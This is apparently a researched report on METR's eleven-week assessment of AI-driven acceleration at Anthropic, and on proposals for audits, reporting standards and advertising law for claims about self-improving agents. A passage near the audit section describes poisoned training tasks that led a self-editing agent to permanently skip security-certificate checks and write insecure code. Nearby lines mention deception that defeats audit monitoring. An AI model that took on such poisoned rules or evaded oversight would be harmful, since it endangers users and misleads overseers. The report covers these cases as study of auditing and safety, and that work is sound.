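Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code, not their quality. Even if the code were perfect, writing it faster would speed up only part of a researcher's work. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the day coding and the rest reading, planning and waiting for results. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the day's work takes 60% + 5% = 65% of the time it used to, so the researcher is only about 1.5 times as fast.

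Because AI makes code easier to write, researchers may also use it for things that were not worth doing before. In a July note on the value of the extra code, METR (2026) lists the possibility that some of it contributes nothing to research, such as code that people have an AI write because they enjoy doing so.

When researchers work faster, the company's progress speeds up by a smaller factor. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is one part of research labour, researchers also need computing power for experiments, and some progress comes from training larger models or buying more data. The July note's guess is that overall progress would be twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive.

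### Eleven weeks of access

METR therefore tried to measure progress directly. Between 12 August and 29 October, its researchers spent about as much time at Anthropic as two and a half full-time workers would have, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

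Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. A company can use a model for months before announcing it, or never announce it, so release dates alone can be badly misleading about when progress happened. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

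Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

### The capability index

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index created by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into a single score by a method from exam scoring, which estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. In the method's standard form,

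share solved = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply success rises with capability. A model solves half of a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. This puts old and new models on one scale even if they never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

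| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, before the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis, with those models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. Brinsa reports that the estimate moves between 1.1 and 2.9 when the assumed spread of task difficulty changes. Benchmark results show fairly well which of two models is better, but the distance between them depends partly on the assumed spread. Suppose the index rises by 10 points one year and 20 the next. If the hardest benchmarks are only half as far apart as the index puts them, the second year's progress was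 also 10 points, and progress didn't speed up. Most of METR's alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the data don't show which is right.

A single jump can also look like a lasting change of pace. Anthropic calculated that its Mythos Preview model scored 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, which put it roughly five months ahead. Opus 4.7, a later model, scored almost on the old trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be explained by one jump, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. METR more cautiously found that the unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible, and noted that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the increase look larger than it was.

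METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates its acceleration. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Even if progress did double, the cause could be larger training runs, more staff or better training methods. Training compute had always been growing, so it could explain faster progress only if its own growth had sped up enough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR, which had Anthropic's internal figures, was confident it could rule this out. Outsiders had been unable to do so. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos Preview, considered unusually heavy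 training compute a possible explanation because it found no reliable estimates for recent models.

For the remaining causes, METR relied more on judgment. It thought that factors other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR calls the estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's employees disagreed with one another. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

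**A late change in training.** The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a rival explanation in November 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that dates from 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were not yet good enough to explain that change. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training later.

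This would also help explain the 1.4 figure. Including OpenAI's models adds a period of fast progress to the baseline, which makes progress since then look less exceptional.

METR's concession about late 2025 leaves room for this explanation, but its 80% figure refers to October 2026. OpenAI's faster pace lasted, which weakens the reply that a new training method gives a single boost and then wears off. To show that AI had taken over as the cause, METR would need evidence from inside the research process. It may have had such evidence, but Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the attribution. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

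**Computing power for experiments.** Training compute goes into the models themselves, while research compute goes into the experiments that lead to them. METR excluded only the first as the cause, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the second deserves much of the credit. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

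If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have more ideas to test, so each unit of research compute becomes more valuable and the company has a strong incentive to increase its research compute by a factor of K too. If it does, progress rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, and AI's direct share is 55% on a logarithmic scale. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary, Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80% and attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, with the other 20% unexplained.

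Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic can keep buying computing power at a constant cost, but concedes that this is probably false. If each doubling raised the cost of further compute about 2.5 times, Anthropic would buy less of it and AI's share could reach 80% after all. Tadepalli also infers the increase in research compute from the company's incentives, whereas METR might have been able to look it up.

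Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI's contribution. Suppose software progress doubles because labour and research compute each double in effect. More productive labour alone would have raised the pace to 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times the old one, so AI accounts for 46% of the gain if it is counted first. More compute alone would have raised the pace to 1.37 times the old one, so AI accounts for 63% if it is counted last. And if the company bought the compute only because AI had made it worth having, AI accounts for 100%. The 100% figure fits the claim that AI is accelerating AI. But the 46% is closer to what Anthropic could still gain from AI if someone capped its research compute, and Tadepalli concludes that such caps would be effective.

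The same choice affects estimates of how much faster researchers must be. Cotra reasons that doubling overall progress requires software progress to run two to three times as fast. If labour and research compute matter equally, and compute doesn't speed up, progress grows with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to be four to nine times as productive (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find.

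Cotra notes that this is close to the average speedup of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls. But METR treated those polls, in which people voted by emoji, as very loose evidence. The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that compute stayed fixed. If research compute had grown in step with productivity, as Tadepalli supposes, a labour speedup of two to three times would have been enough at the start.

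### A controlled comparison

An experiment could separate AI's effect from other changes at a company, and METR has run a small one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives a model further training. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

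The pilot comes close to a swap test. Two improvers, each a person with a model, start from the same script with the same amount of human time. Only the model differs, so hiring, training methods and research compute can't explain a difference in results. But the script has a clear measure of success, while a researcher at Anthropic also has to decide which problems are worth working on. The pilot also compares two models rather than work with and without AI. Its 1.8 measures how fast people work at one task, so it isn't directly comparable to METR's 1.9 for the company, which measures how fast models improve.

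### What Anthropic redacted, and who paid

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to redact information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

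The redactions weaken some conclusions more than others. Outsiders can partly check the acceleration, since nostalgebraist found Anthropic's change of pace in the ordinary public index, but they have very little evidence to check the 80% figure against. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to rely on METR's statement that it saw none likely to stop further acceleration. Access to the redacted evidence would not have settled the argument, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, but it would have let other researchers argue for different ones.

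Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research and that it was hard to say how much. METR reported Anthropic's rationale without endorsing it, according to Brinsa, and said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

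An audit inside an AI company can be published with less missing than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. That report assessed whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers. Evidence of how a company improves its models is probably more useful to competitors, so more of it will tend to be missing from an audit of research speed.

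METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic. However, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies give METR access and free tokens. METR used the tokens here mostly for data analysis. Its dependence on access is probably more serious, because it cannot repeat the assessment unless Anthropic invites it back. It is hard to say which result Anthropic would have preferred. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and fast progress might attract investors, but its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down.

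### The February and August risk reports

METR has also reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on the risks of automated research. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automating research in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. Part of the case rested on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

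METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. Later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded METR. Anthropic then planned changes to the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still noted that the argument relied substantially on internal evidence that the public could not see, and said that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

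By August, Anthropic was estimating how much AI accelerated its research. In its public report, it said AI had made the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR could read. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

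The public sentence accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess. But a difference of 0.03 is not meaningful when the uncertainty is so much larger, and omitting that uncertainty made the estimate look firmer than it was.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. As Cotra explains, a model crosses it if progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company told investors in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's measure differs slightly from the policy's because its baseline may include an unusually slow period, while the policy specifies the fastest one.

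In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Readers of the public report in August learned only that Anthropic's research speedup had not reached a factor of two. The private wording came out in November, in METR's review.

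## Proposals for independent audits, and the law on unsupported claims

METR examined Anthropic on terms that let Anthropic refuse requests and remove much of the strongest evidence. Few companies that advertise self-improving agents have accepted even that much scrutiny. An audit would depend less on a company's goodwill if the company and the auditor agreed beforehand on what to hand over, test and publish.

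### A reporting standard for each claim

Chen and colleagues coded 114 papers on self-improving systems and turned their findings into a reporting standard. Researchers would meet the general requirements in the first row, plus only the requirements for the claims they make. For example, a team that claims only that its agent improved would not need to run a swap test.

| Claim | Always report | Report where it applies |
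|---|---|---|
| Any claim | The claim and its scope; the development signal and the final test, with their tasks and graders; how the team chose the reported version; the number of candidates and runs; the cost | Changes to the evaluator, with scores on a fixed reference; human repairs |
| Better product | Final and initial agent on tasks unused for any selection; how the final grader relates to the development judge | A budget-matched baseline, if the loop gets the credit; a run with shuffled feedback or a noise-aware acceptance rule, if the loop scored many candidates; checks on any model judge |
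| Accumulation | Test scores at rounds named in advance, with development scores for the same rounds | The period over which gains accumulate |
| Repeatability | Two or more loop reruns, their spread and the quantity estimated | The number of runs that the stated precision requires |
| Improver gain | A swap test, with the direction and uncertainty of the difference | Comparisons with a frozen improver, as supporting evidence; inconclusive results |
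| Compounding | Repeated swap tests, the quantity said to grow, and total cost | – |

A team that can't afford to rerun its loop may still publish, but it should limit its claim to the one run it has.

Several items address problems in the papers themselves. In one robotics study, the loop accepted a change only after it passed replays, paired trials and a held-out task. Over 123 rounds, the robot never completed the task it was meant to learn, and people repaired the scaffold about twice for every accepted change. A reader who saw only the count of accepted changes would have thought the project was going well.

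Of the 90 papers that call their own systems recursively self-improving, 11 report whichever version scored best on the final benchmark, which probably inflates the reported score. In a study called Athanor, the developers retested 23 of their best candidates, and in 19 cases the first score was above the average of the later ones.

The grader can matter as much. A panel that included the Red Queen Gödel Machine's own grader scored the system's evolved mathematical prover above a human-built one. Without that grader, the evolved prover scored 4.03 and the human-built one 4.08.

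"Cost" is also ambiguous. It can mean the cost of running an agent, the cost of the search that found it, or the total cost, including failed candidates and human work. A fair comparison of two agents gives them equal running budgets, and a fair comparison of two search methods gives them equal search budgets. The total cost determines whether the loop was worth running. Giving two methods the same number of proposals doesn't ensure that any of these costs are equal, because one proposal can use far more computation than another.

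Only 6 of the 90 papers come close to the full standard by combining tests across rounds, audited reruns and a budget-matched baseline. The standard also covers only what researchers report, which someone else still has to check.

### An audit of one product claim

Suppose a company that sells an agent for rebooking cancelled flights wants to advertise that since January the agent "has taught itself to complete a fifth more rebookings". The company's records show that the share of requests the agent completed rose from 50% to 60%.

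Before any testing, the company writes down what the sentence means. "Complete" means the traveller gets a valid ticket within the stated budget without an employee stepping in. "Taught itself" means the gain came from skills and notes the agent wrote. The company and the auditor also agree on the number of test requests and the method of analysis, and commit to publishing the result whatever it is.

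The company then hands over:

- complete copies of the January agent and the current one, with the model version each uses
- the history of changes, showing who or what made each one
- a log of human interventions and a list of all runs, including failed ones
- the tasks and grading instructions that guided the loop
- the cost of running both agents and of the learning itself

The model has not changed, but the history shows that engineers added a better fare-search tool in April and that the current agent uses more computation on each request. The auditor therefore builds two more versions of the January agent and runs them, the original January agent and the current agent in a simulated booking system on 1,000 requests the company has never seen. Ordinary code checks most tickets against the budget, and people who don't know which version they are judging settle the doubtful cases.

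| Version (invented results) | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| January agent | 50% |
| January agent with the engineers' tool | 54% |
| January agent with the tool and as much computation as the current agent | 55% |
| Current agent | 60% |

Out of 1,000 requests, the current agent completes 110 that the best-equipped January version fails, and fails 60 that the January version completes. The net gain is 50 requests, or 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 7.5. The advertised gain of a fifth would have raised the completion rate from the January version's 55% to 66%, or 11 points, so the result contradicts the advertisement. It does support the smaller claim that what the agent taught itself raised completed rebookings by about 9%.

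The auditor publishes the four scores, the interval, the dates and versions, the human changes, and the kinds of request in the test. The auditor also states that the test covered one deployment and did not examine whether the agent will keep improving. The company can keep the skills secret. The auditor has no reason to run a swap test, because the company never said that its improver got better. If the advertisement had said "and it learns faster every month", the audit would have required more work than the fee covered.

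### Four forms of access

The imagined auditor needed more access than most outsiders get. The options differ in what they can establish:

| Form of access | What an outsider can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Whether a released agent reaches its published score | Answers leak, and developers can tune for the benchmark |
| Sealed test run by an outsider | Whether one version beats another on tasks the company hasn't seen | The company may submit a version that customers don't use |
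| Supervised access to logs and old versions | Who made each change, and how many attempts failed | The records may be incomplete |
| Cryptographic or hardware proof | Which version the auditor tested | The test itself may still be poor |

Auditors need the logs to verify a claim that an agent improved *itself*, because test scores can't show who wrote the changes. If the claim is only that the product got better, a sealed test is enough.

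The simplest technical proof is a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. A company can publish the hash of its agent in January without revealing the agent. In September the auditor recomputes the hash from the copy it receives, and a match shows that nobody has weakened the old agent to make the new one look better. The company can also include in each change log entry the hash of the previous entry, so that nobody can later rewrite the history unnoticed. But this check won't catch an entry that was false when it was written.

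Hashes are less useful for the model, because many vendors rent theirs from another company and never hold the file. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest that auditors use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined matches the one the company has deployed. This offers less certainty than a hash, but it checks whether customers get the version that passed, which a hash of the submitted files does not.

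A secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor, can provide stronger proof. It runs a program without letting the machine's owner look inside, and it can produce a signed record of what it ran. A company could then submit its agent and an auditor its test questions without exposing either. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried such evaluations with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips, though only with small systems that were not in production.

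The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the US government to speed this work up. In a 2026 report, it proposes a consortium of government and industry to build test facilities for verification hardware, fund prizes and plan a fully verifiable data centre. The proposal is mainly meant to let rival companies and countries check each other's compliance with agreements about AI development. A customer who wants to know whether a rebooking agent has learned anything can find out with hashes and a sealed test, without such hardware.

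### Audits of frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues propose regular independent audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The auditors would check safety and security claims using information that the public can't see. The proposal defines four levels of assurance.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
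| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system, through its ordinary interface, and a little internal information | Gaps between written policy and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, computing records, internal decisions; interviews across the company | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
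| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They call the cost figures very uncertain. They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible, but thought that with heavy investment level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic included the interviews specified for level 2 but not the access to models.

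The proposal leaves out companies that only build products on other firms' models, a group that includes many sellers of self-improving agents. It also concerns safety, not whether a product keeps getting better. The levels are still useful for judging audits of improvement claims because they show what the auditor took on trust. At level 1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says about itself. At level 2, the auditor reproduces a sample of the company's evaluations, which can expose cherry-picked results.

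Brundage and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions about a whole company from the part the auditor saw. One version of this mistake is to examine only the best-behaved system. A vendor could similarly show the auditor only its most successful customer, and the auditor might confirm a real gain that few other customers share.

Audits can also go wrong by assuming that the audited configuration stays the same. Self-improving agents make this problem worse because they are supposed to change after the audit. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with Hyperagents, a system that can edit both its task-solving agent and its own improvement procedure. Researchers gave it poisoned practice tasks involving self-signed security certificates, which browsers normally reject. The system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and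 wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further improvement on clean tasks. An audit completed before the poisoned tasks would have been accurate at the time but soon out of date.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold, and want auditors to monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously. For the rebooking agent, the certificate could name the audited version and expire after a set number of updates. Pu and colleagues point out that when the improvement mechanism changes, the tests and safeguards that govern later updates need to be reassessed too. A change to that mechanism should therefore end the certificate sooner than another saved note would.

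### Reporting how far AI research is automated

For companies whose models help to build the next models, researchers have proposed regular reporting instead of one-off audits. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, list 14 measures. Some come from experiments, such as comparing AI systems, people, and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Others come from surveys of staff or from company records, including:

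- how researchers divide their time
- how the company divides its computing power among research activities
- computing costs as a share of all research spending
- which actions AI systems may take without human approval
- how often AI-produced work turns out to have defects, at each level of human review

No single measure is enough to show that a company has automated its research. A company might spend a larger share of its budget on computing because AI has replaced researchers, or because chips have become more expensive. If researchers also spend less time writing code and AI systems need fewer approvals, automation becomes the more likely explanation.

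Some of these records would have helped with the dispute about why Anthropic's progress sped up. A record of computing use over time would show whether the company's computing power for experiments had grown, but not whether Anthropic bought the extra power because AI had made experiments more worthwhile.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the more sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry totals. IFP generally prefers publication, except for some details of new breakthroughs. It argues that most leading companies already understand the technical measures, so publishing them would reveal little, and that the public interest in company-level figures outweighs commercial concerns. IFP's approach is more useful for checking one company's claim, because industry totals would not show that company's figures.

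IFP nevertheless opposes making most of this disclosure compulsory and wants legal duties to focus on managing risk and reporting incidents. Voluntary disclosure does happen. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reports that, in a single week of September, two leading labs described AI's growing role in building its successors. But a company that discloses voluntarily can stop when the figures become unflattering.

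According to IFP, two existing state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, make frontier developers publish their safety frameworks, but neither requires disclosures specific to automated research. Two federal bills introduced in 2026 would require reports about models that companies use internally, but neither is aimed at advertising. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from these models. The other bill, introduced in June, would require incident reports about internal models that, among other things, prove able to speed up AI research substantially.

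The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* says that society now relies mainly on "faith in the frontier labs", but it opposes imposing standards for now because it doubts that policymakers could design good ones. This objection is stronger against detailed rules on how to run AI research than against a duty to keep records, because a legislature can ask a company how much of its research is automated without knowing how much should be.

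### Cost, secrecy, independence and gaming

A small vendor can't pay $300,000 to check one sentence of advertising, but it may not have to. The imagined audit needed 4,000 runs, which would cost $4,000 at a dollar each, plus the auditor's time. Frontier audits cost more because they examine a whole company. Brundage and colleagues would match the level of assurance to the harm that a mistaken audit could do, and by that rule most claims about office software need only a modest check. A claim to have a better improver can still be expensive to check, even for a small company, because of the swap tests.

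Companies also worry about trade secrets. Auditors can work on the company's premises, use its monitored computers and sign confidentiality agreements. Companies considering a merger already let separate "clean teams" inspect sensitive files. The board and sometimes a regulator would receive the full report, and the public would receive a shorter one. This protects the company, but the shorter report can omit the evidence outsiders most need, as happened with METR's assessment. Brundage and colleagues propose a partial remedy borrowed from financial auditing. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion instead of leaving the matter open.

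An auditor who depends on a company for fees or future access has a reason to be lenient. Proposed safeguards include disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that inspects the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms. From level 3 up, someone other than the audited company would pay for the audit. Many of the proposal's authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it is a reason for the inspecting body to be independent of them too.

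Companies can also prepare for the test instead of improving the product. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to run tests where the company can't watch. The sealed acceptance loop, which returns only yes or no, follows the same principle during development. A company could still hire three auditors and publish only the most favorable report. Standard contracts could forbid this, and a public register of every audit begun would reveal any that a company abandoned.

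### The rule on evidence in the United States

None of these proposals gives a vendor much reason to submit to an audit before it advertises, but advertising law does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, treats an objective (testable) claim as deceptive if the seller had no reasonable basis for it when making it. A company therefore can't normally defend an advertisement with a test it ran after a complaint.

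How much evidence is reasonable depends on the product, the claim, the harm if it is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field consider adequate. A seller that says tests prove a claim needs to have tests that prove it.

Research standards carry some legal weight because the law takes expert opinion into account. If specialists agree that a claim of self-improvement needs held-out tasks and a frozen control, a company without them will find it harder to argue that it had a reasonable basis for its claim. But few papers that claim a better improver include a full swap test, so a company could fairly ask why it should need better evidence than a scientific paper.

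The rule also lets the FTC act against a claim that is merely unproved. A competitor who sues under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising, generally has to show that the claim is false or misleading, and nobody has that proof for most slogans about self-improvement. A claim that cites tests is easier for a competitor to attack. State attorneys general are also applying long-standing consumer protection and advertising laws to AI products, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026).

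### Four cases about exaggerated AI

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. It said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC's complaint, the model worked effectively only on academic writing, and independent testing on general text found an accuracy of 53%, little better than chance. The FTC finalized its settlement in August 2025. Workado paid no fine, but it may not make claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence, and it had to notify customers and file compliance reports.

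The 98% figure may have been accurate for one kind of text, but the advertiser applied it to all kinds. A vendor of self-improving agents could easily make the same mistake by measuring a 30% gain on its own test set and advertising a 30% better agent.

Delphia, an investment adviser, told clients that it used their data "to make our artificial intelligence smarter" and so predict which companies would succeed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Delphia made such claims between 2019 and 2023 without having the capabilities it described. Delphia told SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not used client data in this way, but it kept making the claim. In March 2024 it agreed to pay $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

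In April 2025, prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They allege that Saniger, who raised more than $40 million, told investors the app completed purchases using AI, when its automation rate was effectively zero and workers in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. An indictment contains only accusations, so it is weaker evidence of how the law applies than a settled order.

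A similar case did end in a settlement in January 2025, when the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a voice system for drive-through restaurants. Presto said the system eliminated human order-taking, but most orders still needed human help. A company that tells investors its improvement loop is "autonomous" while engineers repair it every day runs a comparable risk.

No regulator or court appears to have decided whether an AI agent improved itself. The closest case is the SEC's against Delphia, which claimed that its system got smarter from clients' data. The SEC did not have to measure any improvement, because Delphia had never used the data in the way it said. A case would be harder if the company did run an improvement loop but had no evidence that the loop helped, because the regulator would have to decide which tests count as adequate.

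The SEC is examining what AI companies tell investors. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports that David Woodcock, head of the SEC's enforcement division, confirmed the review in October. Neither earlier staff guidance on AI disclosure nor an advisory committee's proposal was binding, so any action would probably rest on the general law against misleading investors. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* adds that the agency's lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly.

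### Britain and the European Union

British advertisers must hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them. The Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's own regulator, can order a company to withdraw an advertisement but can't fine it. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers.

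In the European Union, a court or authority can require a trader to prove a factual claim made to consumers, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or too weak. A separate directive on misleading advertising gives similar powers over claims made to businesses, which are the main customers of companies such as Decagon and Salesforce. In principle, a European authority could therefore ask such a vendor for its frozen control without first showing that the agent had failed to improve.

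### How vague wording escapes

These rules apply to claims that someone could test. Courts call the rest "puffery", meaning praise so general or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. EU law likewise allows exaggerated statements that nobody is meant to take literally. "The smartest agent you'll ever hire" would probably count as puffery.

Slogans about self-improvement are harder to classify. Nous Research says Hermes "gets more capable the longer it runs", which describes a change that someone could measure but doesn't specify a task, amount or period. Salesforce's "Each spin of the wheel makes the next one faster" could be a statement about speed or only a metaphor. Context can decide how a slogan is classified, since a loose phrase looks more like a statement of fact beside a graph of rising scores.

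A company can also say that by "self-improving" it meant only that the agent stores notes, which is true even if the notes are useless. But under FTC policy, an advertisement that conveys two meanings to reasonable customers is deceptive if one of them is false. So the company's own definition would not protect it if many buyers took "self-improving" to mean that the agent gets better at its work. The FTC would still have to show that they did, perhaps with a survey.

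The law therefore puts more pressure on companies that give figures. Intercom says that Fin's average resolution rate rises by 1% every month, which is an objective claim that needs support. The Hermes slogan gives a customer much less information and would be harder to challenge.
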